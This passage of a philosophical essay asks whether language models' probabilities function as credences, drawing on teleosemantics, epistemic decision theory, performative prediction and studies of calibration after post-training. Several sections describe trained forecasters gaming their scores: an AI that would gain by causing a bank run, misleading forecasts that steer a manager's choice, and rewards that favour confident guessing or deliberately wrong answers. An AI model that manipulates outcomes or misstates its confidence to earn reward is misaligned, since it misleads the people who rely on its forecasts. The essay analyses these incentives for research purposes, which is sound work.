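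Of the experiments Williams discusses, the closest to this is by Chen and colleagues, who identified directions in two models' activations that corresponded to latitude and longitude. When they moved the activations for a city away from its true coordinates, the models became much worse at saying which country it was in. This is good evidence that the models used the structure. But the researchers counted true answers instead of probable ones, although both models had only been pretrained. They also did not compare the effect with that of disturbing a structure based on word statistics. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether the models relied on a map of the world or of how people write about it.

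### Flies, food and small dark things

This dispute resembles an old problem about the signal that small, dark, moving things trigger in a frog's visual system. Where frogs evolved, such things were usually flies, which frogs eat, so the signal might mean that there is a fly, food, or a small, dark, moving thing. Neander favours the last reading, and Millikan favours food.

Millière and Buckner explain that theories of representation appeal to functions in such cases to allow for error. If the signal has the function of detecting flies, it is wrong when a bee causes it. If it simply meant whatever caused it, and bees sometimes did, it would mean "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. But a history of selection doesn't obviously settle whether the function is to detect flies, food or small dark things, because in the past these nearly always occurred together.

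Shea's test is to identify what made a disposition stable, and it gives a clearer answer for a network's output probabilities than for the frog. Williams explains that nutrition is part of what made the frog's snapping stable. In pretraining, the program would have made exactly the same changes to the weights if the facts had been different but the text the same, whereas different text would have led to different changes even if the facts had stayed the same. The match with the text therefore explains why the network's dispositions became stable, and truth contributes only by influencing what people write.

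A network's internal states are more like the frog's signal. Suppose flies gather around a certain plant, and a frog learns to wait beside it. The frog succeeds by catching flies, but it may have a state that represents the plant, because recognizing the plant helps it find them. Similarly, a network succeeds in pretraining by predicting tokens, but it may have a state that represents which city is Australia's capital, because this helps it predict them. However, a state that represents which city careful authors name as the capital would help just as much, as long as those authors were right.

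One way to choose between such contents is to look at how the state's consumers use it. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* gives the example of a monkey alarm call that means there is a leopard because the monkeys that hear it run into the trees, the right response to a leopard. In a network, the consumers of a state are the later layers. If they used it only to choose between the words "Canberra" and "Sydney", it might represent only a pair of words. If they also used it to work out where Australia's parliament meets and how far an ambassador in Melbourne has to travel to reach it, the state would be better explained as a record of which city is the capital. But these are still ways of predicting text, so they don't completely rule out that the state is a record of what authors say.

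*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that current models have serious difficulty meeting teleosemantics' requirement of a suitable history of selection. It concludes that the internal states of pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics, which describe how often words appear together. It also argues that further training redirects these states towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their annotations of the model's outputs, rather than towards the world itself.

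That conclusion is plausible for the output probabilities, which the program compares directly with the text. For internal states, the nature of the loss is not enough to establish it. Two networks can produce the same outputs even if one uses a record of capitals and the other uses pairs of words. Their histories of selection might support different descriptions of their internal states, because different properties of those states helped to lower the loss.

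Neither description may be right. In their blog post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's states may not correspond to human concepts at all. For example, a network might have a state for the cities that people treat as important when they write about a country, but no separate state for capitals. That state would be about the world in some way, but it would not be a credence that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

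### Meaning that comes from a shared language

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod argues that language models use words meaningfully, without settling what their internal states represent. He thinks it implausible that the models have mental states that are about things, so he doesn't rely on theories of mental content, which explain how thoughts can be about something. He instead applies two theories of linguistic content, which explain how words can be about something and which can draw on a language that already exists. These are Gareth Evans's account of naming practices and Millikan's account of linguistic meaning.

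On Evans's account, as Grindrod applies it, a model can use names that people have established, but it cannot sustain a naming practice as people do through their dealings with the thing named. A model could therefore use "Canberra" to name the city by taking part in a practice that people maintain, without needing an internal state that training had selected for tracking Canberra.

Grindrod also rejects the argument that models trained only to predict missing words must be insensitive to meaning. The word vectors that networks learn have proved useful in many other tasks that involve meaning, such as translation and identifying the intended sense of a word. This supports the idea that a word's pattern of use contains a good deal of information about its meaning.

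If Grindrod is right, a model that writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has produced a meaningful and true sentence. That would remove one obstacle to treating its probabilities as credences about Australia, because they would have a proposition to be about. But the probability of producing a sentence is not the same as confidence that the sentence is true. A spinner could point to "The capital of Australia is Canberra" 60% of the time and to "The capital of Australia is Sydney" the other 40%. Both sentences would be meaningful because English already exists, but nobody would conclude that the spinner was 60% confident that Canberra is the capital.

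## Accuracy by matching the world and accuracy by changing it

Someone who forecasts that a shop window will break can earn a good score by studying the window or by throwing a stone at it, because the score depends only on the forecast and the outcome. So even if training selected a number for its accuracy, we still need to ask how the number came to match the facts.

Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, explain the difference with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did. If he buys margarine and the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. Philosophers say that beliefs and desires have opposite directions of fit, because a belief succeeds by matching the world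 and a desire succeeds when the world comes to match it. Credences, like the detective's record, are supposed to match the world.

### Credences that make themselves accurate

In *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, Jennifer Carr imagines a yoga student whose chance of doing a handstand equals the student's own credence in success. If that credence is *x*, the expected Brier penalty is

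*x*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *x*)*x*² = *x*(1 − *x*).

This is 0.25 when *x* is 0.5, 0.09 when *x* is 0.9, and zero when *x* is 0 or 1. A student who cared only about accuracy should therefore become certain of either success or failure, and it makes no difference which.

Carr thinks a credence of 0.5 can still be reasonable. The student's evidence favours neither outcome, and it would be strange if that evidence supported certainty of success and certainty of failure but nothing in between.

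In Hilary Greaves's case of the Imps, the most accurate credences require someone to deny what she can plainly see. Emily is looking at a child playing on the grass. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and if her credence that there is a child in front of her is *y*, each of them will come out with a chance of 1 − *y*/2. If Emily believes her eyes, each chance is 0.5, and the best she can do is to have a credence of 0.5 about each of the ten, for a total expected penalty of 2.5. If she persuades herself that there is no child in front of her, she incurs a penalty of 1 for that, but all ten are sure to come out and she can be certain that they will. In general, if her other credences match the chances, the total is

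(1 − *y*)² + 10(1 − *y*/2)(*y*/2) = 1 + 3*y* − 1.5*y*²,

which rises steadily from 1 to 2.5 as *y* goes from 0 to 1.

Under log loss, Emily would receive an infinite penalty for a credence of 0 in the visible child. But she could still cut her expected total loss from 6.93 to 4.16 by lowering that credence to about 0.06. Konek and Levinstein note that one can construct a similar case for any measure of accuracy.

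### Carr's dilemma

The advice to become certain, or to deny the visible child, comes from ordinary decision theory, in which we work out how accurate each credence would be if the person adopted it. Accuracy-first epistemologists usually hold the probabilities of the outcomes fixed at the person's present credences instead, and ignore any effect of adopting new ones.

Suppose the yoga student's present credence is 0.5. On the ordinary calculation, a credence of 1 has an expected penalty of zero, because adopting it would guarantee the handstand. If the probability of the handstand is instead held fixed at 0.5, a credence of 1 has an expected penalty of 0.5, which is worse than the 0.25 for staying at 0.5. Strict propriety guarantees only that people's present credences have the lowest expected penalty on the second calculation.

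Carr argues that both calculations have a serious problem. The ordinary one fits the idea that credences aim at accuracy, but it rules out the reasonable credence of 0.5. It can even favour credences that break the laws of probability. If success requires the student's credence in success to be 0.5 or less, the most accurate credences available are 0.5 in success and 0 in failure. The second calculation avoids these results, but it sometimes favours credences that people can be certain are less accurate than others they could adopt. So we can't justify it as a way of getting closer to the truth. Carr prefers it anyway, and concludes that its rules need a different justification. Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, also deny that propriety belongs in epistemic decision theory, properly understood.

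### States and acts

Konek and Levinstein reply by distinguishing the act of adopting a credence from the state of having one. We judge acts by their effects and epistemic states by how well they fit the world, and only the second judgement concerns epistemic rationality. If Emily wants only accuracy, her best act is to deny that the visible child is there. But this leaves her in an irrational state, because she can tell that a state with credence 1 in all eleven children would be more accurate than her own. In a case structured like the handstand, they accept every credence as rational, since each matches the chance it produces.

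They compare two ways of choosing a present. One is to buy your partner socks and a pill that makes people want socks. The other is to find out what your partner already wants. The first may produce a better match, but only the second fits the gift to your partner's wishes. They say rules for credences are good means to the second kind of accuracy, which comes from fitting credences to the world.

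In *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future*, Marxen objects with the example of a new car and a used car that have the same market value today, though the new one will lose more value once someone buys it. How a car came to have its price isn't what makes it valuable, but a buyer who wants a valuable car should still consider how buying it will change the price. Similarly, even if accuracy is all that makes a credence good, the effects of adopting that credence could still matter to anyone pursuing accuracy.

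Pettigrew responds to the Imps by accepting the ordinary calculation and explaining away our intuitions, which he attributes to a rule of thumb that fails only in bizarre cases. Marxen answers that self-fulfilling credences are common. For instance, an office worker might know that about 40% of workdays are terrible, and that being certain of a terrible day is depressing enough to cause one. Under the ordinary calculation, the worker should be certain that the day will be terrible.

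Marxen's objection is strong if rules for credences are supposed to be means of acquiring accuracy. It is weaker against the claim that credences have the detective's direction of fit, because that claim doesn't require credences to be means to anything. The argument from training depends on the claim about direction of fit, since a number selected for making itself true would have the wrong function for a credence.

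### Giving up one truth for others

Emily also gives up accuracy about one proposition to gain accuracy about ten others. Berker (2013) argues in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions* that such trade-offs never justify a belief. On this view, if an atheist scientist could get a research grant only by coming to believe in God, that belief would be unjustified even though the research would lead to many new true beliefs.

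Berker argues that restricting the aim to the accuracy of present beliefs doesn't remove the problem. Suppose someone knows that exactly one of three equally plausible statements is false. Believing all three would give them two true beliefs and one false one, but they ought to suspend judgement. A proper scoring rule gives the right result here, since credences of 1 in all three statements have a total Brier score of 1, while credences of ⅔ have a lower, and so better, total of 0.67. But it doesn't solve the case of the scientist, whose gains come from the effects of the belief.

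Pretraining constantly trades accuracy on some texts for accuracy on others, because the program averages the loss over many texts. A change to the weights that raises the loss by 0.10 on one text and lowers it by 0.01 on each of twenty others lowers the average. A poor probability about an obscure town may therefore persist because the weights that produce it reduce the loss on other texts. Berker's argument is about justification, so it doesn't show that this probability lacks the function of being accurate. But it is a good reason not to infer from a low average loss that training selected each probability for its own accuracy.

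### Text already written and text the model writes

During pretraining, a network's predictions don't affect the text that follows, so the network can't lower its loss by changing the facts, as Emily does. Pretraining therefore gives token probabilities the detective's direction of fit, although they have to fit text.

The direction of fit changes when someone uses the model to write. At a temperature of 1, with no tokens excluded, the sampling program picks each token with exactly the probability the network gave it. The model is then in the yoga student's position, and its next-token probabilities are perfectly calibrated whatever they are. They work more like the shopping list than the detective's record. Comparing a model's token probabilities with its own writing therefore can't test how well it predicts.

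Suppose developers trained a model to minimize log loss on text it wrote itself, and gave it credit for choosing text that was easy to predict. The model could reduce its loss to zero by writing the same word forever. Log loss would still be strictly proper, but the training would select for repetition.

### Forecasts that change events

A forecast is performative if it affects what it predicts. Suppose publishing a probability *q* that a festival will sell out makes people hurry to buy tickets, so that the chance of selling out is *p* = 0.64 + 0.2*q*. The honest forecast is 0.8, because publishing it makes the chance 0.8.

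| Forecast | Resulting chance | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.160 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.154 |

The forecaster lowers its expected penalty by exaggerating. As in Pettigrew's example of the candidate, the expected penalty is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out that the first term measures the error in the forecast and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. Exaggerating adds 0.006 to the first term but takes 0.012 off the second.

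Log loss has the same weakness. The earlier proof that it is strictly proper held *p* constant while *q* varied. If *p* depends on *q*, the slope of the expected loss becomes

(*q* − *p*)/[*q*(1 − *q*)] + *p*′(*q*) ln[(1 − *q*)/*q*],

where *p*′(*q*) is how fast the chance changes with the forecast. At an honest forecast the first term is zero. The second is zero only if a small change in the forecast has no effect on the chance or the forecast is exactly 0.5. For the festival it is 0.2 × ln 0.25 = −0.28, so forecasting slightly more than 0.8 lowers the expected loss.

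Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove general results of this kind in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023). They call a forecast a fixed point if it equals the probability the forecaster gives the event after making the forecast.

- For every strictly proper rule, there are situations in which the only fixed point is not the forecast with the best expected score. If the way forecasts influence events varies smoothly and at random, the best forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.
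- The error has an upper limit that depends on the rule and on how strongly forecasts affect events. For the Brier score with two outcomes, the error is at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 0.5. For the festival that is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, which is exactly the gap between 0.9 and 0.82.
- If there are two outcomes and a known limit on the influence, some rule makes the error as small as one likes. However, any such rule punishes the same small error vastly more at some probabilities than at others.
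- With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can do this. For weak influences, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the influence.

Oesterheld and colleagues also give an example in which a newspaper's AI forecasts whether there will be a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Their formula for how the forecast affects the chance of a run has fixed points, where the two are equal, at 10%, 60% and 90%. With this formula, the best forecast under the Brier score is 100%. That forecast makes the chance of a run 94.6% and has an expected penalty of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the honest forecast of 10%. Under log loss, the best forecast is about 97%. A system trained to minimize either penalty would have an incentive to cause the run.

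When a forecaster predicts what would happen under each possible decision, the forecast can't change the probabilities it is about, but it can still change which decision people make. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example of this, restated here in terms of projects. A manager picks whichever of two projects has the higher forecast of success, and the true chances are 50% and 25%. If the forecaster is honest, the manager picks the first project, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster says 20% for the first and 25% for the second, the manager picks the second, the expected penalty falls to 0.19, and nobody tests the false forecast.

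Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general. One of their remedies is to estimate the forecast's error from repeated outcomes and penalize only that error, not the outcome's unpredictability. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan 2022) adds audits to the model and constructs a simple class of rules that discourage manipulation.

### How the training program assigns credit

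Whether training rewards influence depends on both the scoring rule and how the program uses the score. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if each update treats the outcome as given, the forecasts settle at fixed points under suitable conditions. For the festival, the slope of the Brier penalty with the chance held constant is 2(*q* − *p*), or 2(0.8*q* − 0.64). The slope is zero at the honest forecast of 0.8, so training stops there. For the handstand, the slope is zero everywhere, so training leaves the credence unchanged.

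A program that instead tries out different forecasts and reinforces those with lower penalties can reinforce a forecast because publishing it changed the event in a way that lowered the penalty. It would push the festival forecast towards 0.9 and the student's credence towards 0 or 1. By Butlin's standard for having goals, this kind of training could produce a forecaster that has low penalties as a goal and changes events to get them.

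### What to check in a training setup

Someone judging a particular model can ask four questions about how developers trained the number:

1. *Was the outcome settled before the model produced the number?* It is in pretraining, and also when developers reward stated confidence on questions with fixed answers.
2. *If not, could anyone act on the number before the outcome was known?* Developers can prevent this by keeping the forecasts secret until the events are over.
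3. *Did each update treat the outcome as given, or did it reinforce whatever led to a low penalty?* If the forecasts could affect events, only the second method selects them for doing so.
4. *Could one output affect how hard the others were to get right?* A model that chooses its own questions, or scores points for predicting its own later steps, may do best by making things easy for itself, as Emily does.

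A strictly proper rule doesn't settle any of these questions. A forecaster trained on events it could influence might be accurate and well calibrated, but training would have favored its probabilities partly because they brought events about, as a successful desire does.

Anyone judging a model's probabilities should distinguish the direction of fit that training selected for from the effects the model has later. Suppose a model trained only on past epidemics forecasts a rise in infections, and the government responds with measures that prevent it. The forecast turns out wrong because it changed the world. But the model's training never rewarded it for changing the world, and the mistake is a failure to match the world, like a mistake in a detective's record.

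## What training after pretraining adds or removes

Most people use only models that developers have trained further after pretraining. This post-training often uses something other than a proper scoring rule, so it could remove a function that pretraining gave a model's probabilities, or give them one that pretraining could not.

Training after pretraining usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which also uses log loss. The model learns to predict example replies in the same way that it learned to predict web pages. The other three kinds of training in the table score text that the model itself writes.

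| Kind of training | What earns a good score | Number it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Example replies | Giving the tokens of the example a high probability | Token probabilities, as forecasts of the example |
| Human ratings | Writing replies that people prefer | Token probabilities, as a means of writing |
| Right-or-wrong grading | Writing a correct final answer | Answer probability, as a means of answering |
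| Scored stated confidence | Writing a correct answer and an accurate probability that it is correct | Stated confidence, as a forecast |

When a model is trained on human ratings or right-or-wrong grading, the program raises the probabilities of the tokens in replies that scored well. A token becomes more probable because writing it earned a reward, whereas in pretraining it becomes more probable because it came next in somebody else's text. Pretraining therefore gives token probabilities the direction of fit of the detective's record, which is supposed to match what the shopper buys. The two later kinds of training give them the direction of fit of the shopping list, which guides what the shopper buys.

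### Human ratings

*The Vector Grounding Problem* describes the usual procedure, in which developers choose prompts, including factual questions with only one true answer, and the model writes several replies to each. People rank the replies by norms such as truthfulness and harmlessness. The developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict how people would rank any reply, and use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model until its replies get high predicted ratings.

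Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training a model on ratings of truthfulness gives it the ultimate function of producing true statements, in addition to its proximate function of predicting tokens. Whether a reply succeeds then depends on the facts. If the model names Sydney as Australia's capital, it has failed at something it is supposed to do, even if it makes such errors often. In their blog post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they also argue that internal states that help the model give true answers survive this training because they carry information about the world.

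*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* replies that such training directs a model's states towards what people believe. The test that counted against pretraining supports this reply, because the program would have changed the weights in exactly the same way if the facts had been different but the raters had made the same judgements. Developers also commonly train the reward model by log loss on which of two responses a person preferred. Log loss is a strictly proper rule, but here it scores forecasts of people's choices.

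How much the difference matters depends on the kind of mistakes raters make. Suppose they judge answers to 100 questions and are wrong about five. A network that always gives the true answer gets approval for 95, while one that always gives the answer the raters believe gets approval for all 100. If the five mistakes come from a popular myth, a network can learn to repeat them, and training will favour doing so. No network can learn them if they are careless slips with no pattern, so the best available policy is then to give the true answer. The reply is therefore convincing about shared misconceptions, but much less so about subjects on which raters are usually right and err at random.

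Using a judge to train a model does not automatically make the model's resulting states about the judge. Students who learned that human cells have 48 chromosomes had a false belief about chromosomes, not a true one about their teachers. But we already take students to have beliefs about the world, whereas it is still in question whether a model has them.

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects that even truthful ratings do not connect a model directly to the world. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so the world selects the frog's visual states, and the frog suffers when they are wrong. A rater, by contrast, compares text with what the rater knows and returns a score, and only the score reaches the model. On Cojocariu's view, training therefore selects text that satisfies people who have a direct connection to the world, without giving the model one.

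Borrowing a standard can't be the whole problem, because a guide dog's habit of stopping at kerbs gets its standard from a trainer and still concerns kerbs. Cojocariu would presumably answer that the dog encounters kerbs for itself. Cojocariu illustrates what the model lacks by imagining settlers who take an Earth-trained language model to Mars. The settlers soon use "outside" differently, since going outside without a suit is fatal, but the model keeps recommending stepping outside for fresh air until someone trains it on the settlers' own writing. Cojocariu compares the model to a map of Earth carried to Mars. The comparison shows that the model's states don't keep up with changes in the world on their own, but a map of Earth does represent Earth.

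The objection rests on Cojocariu's view that a word refers to something only through a speaker's experience of the world. If that is right, training on text could not give a model credences about Australia, whatever the scoring rule. Someone who rejects this view can still accept the narrower point that the raters decide what counts as true.

Human ratings are also a poor way to make a model's confidence accurate. A rater who reads "I'm 70% sure it's Canberra" can check whether the answer is right, but can't tell from one reply whether 70% was the right figure. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn this preference from their ratings. Training may then favor statements of confidence that persuade raters, whether or not they are accurate.

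The effect on answer probabilities is easier to calculate. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, in proportion to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. Suppose the pretrained model gave "Canberra" 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.4, and the reward model gives Canberra one point more. If *b* is the strength of the penalty, the best new probability *q* for "Canberra" satisfies

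*q*/(1 − *q*) = (0.6/0.4) × e^(1/*b*).

The value of *q* is 0.92 when *b* is 0.5 and 0.99 when *b* is 0.25. Each figure combines an old frequency with the size of a reward and a setting that the developers chose, so neither is a frequency in the text or the strength of the evidence about Australia.

### Right-or-wrong grading

Training doesn't always need a rater. For mathematics problems, a program can compare the model's final answer with a stored one, and for programming tasks it can run the model's code against tests. Cojocariu's objection is weaker for code, since the reward depends on what the code does when it runs and not on anyone's opinion of the text.

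The usual scheme gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a guess has probability *p* of being correct, its expected score is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

Abstaining scores 0, so guessing has a higher expected score whenever *p* is above zero, even if the guess is a random one at a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves more generally that abstaining is never the best response under such a scheme, whatever the test-taker believes about the answers. In an example it gives from May 2025, the model DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, but only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

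Developers often compare finished models on tests that use the same grading. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

Right-or-wrong grading also changes the answer probability. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model's evidence gives the first a 70% chance of being correct, and the model writes it with probability *q*. The model's expected score is 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*), which is 0.58 if *q* is 0.7 and 0.70 if *q* is 1. These scores equal 1 minus the penalties for plain distance, the rule that rewards a forecaster for pretending to be certain. Right-or-wrong grading is therefore an improper scoring rule for the answer probability when it is read as a credence. Always giving the likelier answer is still a sensible way to choose answers.

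Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right therefore loses one point on average by answering, while one with a 95% chance gains half a point.

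This scheme closely resembles the decision Gibbard's ticket buyer faces. If we multiply all the scores by 1 − *t*, a correct answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*, which is what someone gains or loses by paying *t* for a ticket worth $1 if the answer is correct. Training on a single threshold only rewards a model for distinguishing chances above it from chances below it. A model trained on many thresholds would do best by distinguishing 0.7 from 0.8 and acting on the difference. Such training would select for something much more like a credence than ordinary right-or-wrong grading does.

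Other researchers have changed the score for abstaining. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer earns zero, and "I don't know" earns *r*, a model should answer only when its probability of being correct, *p*, is greater than *r*. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate values of *r* substantially reduced wrong answers without badly damaging performance, especially in larger models.

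*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with a score that rated "I don't know" as highly as a correct answer. The model had rarely abstained before this training, but afterward it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set about lesser-known facts. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. It mostly abstained where it would otherwise have been wrong, so something in the network distinguished the questions it could answer from those it couldn't. Abstaining never scored worse than answering, so something else in the training must have kept the model from abstaining on the remaining 44.8%.

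### Calibration before and after

If proper scoring produces calibrated answer probabilities, training that doesn't use it should be able to destroy the calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in over 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style, with models of 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. Pretrained models that answered directly were almost always well calibrated, whatever their size. Many post-trained models were poorly calibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

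The most informative comparison involved three versions of Mistral-7B. The first was only pretrained, the second also had supervised fine-tuning, and the third had supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. The first two were fairly well calibrated and the third was much worse. Supervised fine-tuning uses log loss on the replies themselves, whereas DPO's loss depends on how the probabilities of two replies compare. In the abstract of the conference version, Nakkiran and colleagues blame "instruction-tuning procedures" in general, but this comparison suggests that the loss matters rather than whether the model learns to follow instructions, though it covers only one family of models.

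Nakkiran and colleagues explain calibration by proposing that pretraining removes any miscalibration the network can easily learn to correct. On this explanation, calibration should depend on the training loss. They prove that a model's confidence in the answers to which it assigns the highest probability is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment based only on that confidence could lower its log loss. The rest of the explanation is partly conjecture, including the assumption that a network can easily learn such an adjustment if it can predict its own answers.

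Researchers tested the explanation as a whole by adding a small set of trainable weights to pretrained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes. These weights learned to predict immediately which answers the model would go on to give to a school maths problem, and how often. The more accurate the predictions were, the better calibrated the model was. Training the weights did not require the correct answers.

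Without log loss on answers, training no longer penalizes overconfidence, which removes that reason to expect the model to be calibrated. The model might still stay calibrated if post-training hardly altered the relevant probabilities.

In 2023, OpenAI published plots showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibrated after reinforcement learning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints them. The plots are now mainly of historical interest, because they concern an old model and the probabilities of single answer letters.

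It would be too simple to conclude that post-training just spoils a model's confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compared three methods on mathematics problems, using token probabilities from models that all started from the same version of Qwen2.5-7B. The most useful method depended on when the researchers took the reading:

- Before the model began to reason, on-policy distillation, in which a model writes text and learns from another model's probabilities for it, gave the best estimates of how hard a problem was.
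- During the reasoning, supervised fine-tuning gave the best signal for when to stop.
- After the reasoning, reinforcement learning gave the best signal for combining several answers into one.

So even a reward that makes a number a worse forecast can leave it useful for comparing answers.

### Scoring the stated confidence

Developers can also apply a proper rule to the probability that the model writes out. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues have the model reason, give an answer, analyse its own uncertainty and then state its confidence *q*. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty for *q*. If the answer has probability *p* of being correct, the expected reward is

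*p* − [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²] = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The last term is zero when *q* equals *p*, so the honest confidence gets the highest score, *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

The correctness term is essential because the model chooses the answer whose correctness it forecasts. Without it, the model could make the forecast easy by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero. The table shows the expected reward under three schemes when the stated confidence is honest.

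| Chance that the answer is correct | Brier penalty alone | Correctness minus Brier penalty | Correctness minus log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Under the Brier penalty alone, a deliberately wrong answer scores better than any uncertain one. Log loss has a similar problem even with the correctness term. Unless the best available answer has at least about a 65% chance of being correct, the model scores higher by giving one it knows is false. Giving correctness more weight would lower this threshold but never to zero, because log loss has no upper limit. Log loss therefore works for pretraining, where the text is already written, but can reward deliberate mistakes when a model picks its own answer. Damani and colleagues show that a suitably weighted version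 of their reward works with any bounded proper rule.

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from some questions, so that those questions lacked the necessary information. They compared the trained model with several alternatives on HotpotQA and on six sets of questions it had not trained on. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, calculated after sorting the answers into ten groups by confidence.

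| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate network to predict correctness | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

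The pretrained model's stated confidence was very badly calibrated, although pretrained models' answer probabilities are usually well calibrated. One would expect this difference if calibration depends on which number is scored during training. Rewarding correctness alone made calibration worse on the unfamiliar questions, while adding the Brier penalty made it much better with almost no loss of accuracy. In a second experiment, with 15,000 mathematics problems, adding the penalty cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and barely changed accuracy.

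The improvement in calibration came mostly from adding the Brier penalty to the reward. When Damani and colleagues prompted the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty in writing, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis.

A model can have low calibration error even when its confidence is uninformative, as with the forecaster who says "30%" every morning. A model that was right 62% of the time and always wrote "62%" would have almost no calibration error and an average Brier score of 0.24. The trained model's score on HotpotQA was only modestly better, at 0.21, but its confidence did carry some information. A correct answer had a 69% chance of receiving higher confidence than a wrong one, compared with 50%, or chance, for the model trained only for correctness.

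Damani and colleagues acknowledge much room for improvement. On unfamiliar questions, the trained model could still give high confidence to several contradictory answers, so that its total confidence exceeded 1. On HotpotQA the total stayed close to 1, although the reward never compared answers with each other.

Later work builds on this method. *RL-ARC* (2026) also rewards correctness minus the Brier penalty, and aims to improve calibration without losing much accuracy. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) compares a reward based only on the Brier score with one that uses a target derived from entropy. The Brier reward trains the model to match its stated probability to whether its answer was correct, while the other trains it to match an estimate of uncertainty that may itself be poorly calibrated.

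Training that scores a model's stated confidence satisfies the third premise of the argument from training better than anything in pretraining does. A strictly proper rule directly scores the probability the model gives that an answer is correct, rather than a probability about what a text will say next. The answer is already fixed when the model states this probability, so stating it can't change the outcome. The remaining gap is that an answer can be correct without matching the stored one. On HotpotQA the program required an exact match, so it counted a true answer in unexpected wording as wrong.

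### When selection for a function stops

If pretraining gave a model's answer probabilities the function of matching frequencies in text, it is unclear what happens to that function when later training stops rewarding the match. In biology, traits have lost, changed and kept their functions. The eyes of some cave fish shrank to remnants because their ancestors moved into the dark, where sight was no use. Penguins' wings now serve for swimming instead of flying. Most eyes are still for seeing because animals that see badly are still at a disadvantage.

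Defining a function as what past selection favoured leaves open how recent the selection must be. It seems better to say that a function lasts only as long as fairly recent selection maintains it. On this view, the remnants of a cave fish's eyes have lost the function of seeing, which is roughly what people mean by calling an organ vestigial. If any past selection counted, the remnants would still be for seeing and would have been failing at it for thousands of generations.

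This view must be applied to networks with some care, because weights do not decay as unused organs do. Mutations gradually damage an eye that no longer helps its owner, but a stored network stays the same until someone changes it. If a developer pretrains a model and leaves it on a disk for ten years, pretraining still explains all of its weights. The passage of time should therefore not remove a network's functions, but further training can if it changes what explains the weights.

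Each outcome is possible in post-training:

- *Kept.* Supervised fine-tuning continues to score token probabilities by log loss, so they keep the function of forecasting text, though the text is now example replies. A penalty for departing from the pretrained model also preserves old probabilities, but because they resemble the earlier ones, whether or not those were accurate.
- *Lost.* Suppose right-or-wrong grading pushes the probability of a model's favourite answer close to 1 on every question. The number then no longer varies with the frequencies it used to match, and nothing in the new training would restore the connection.
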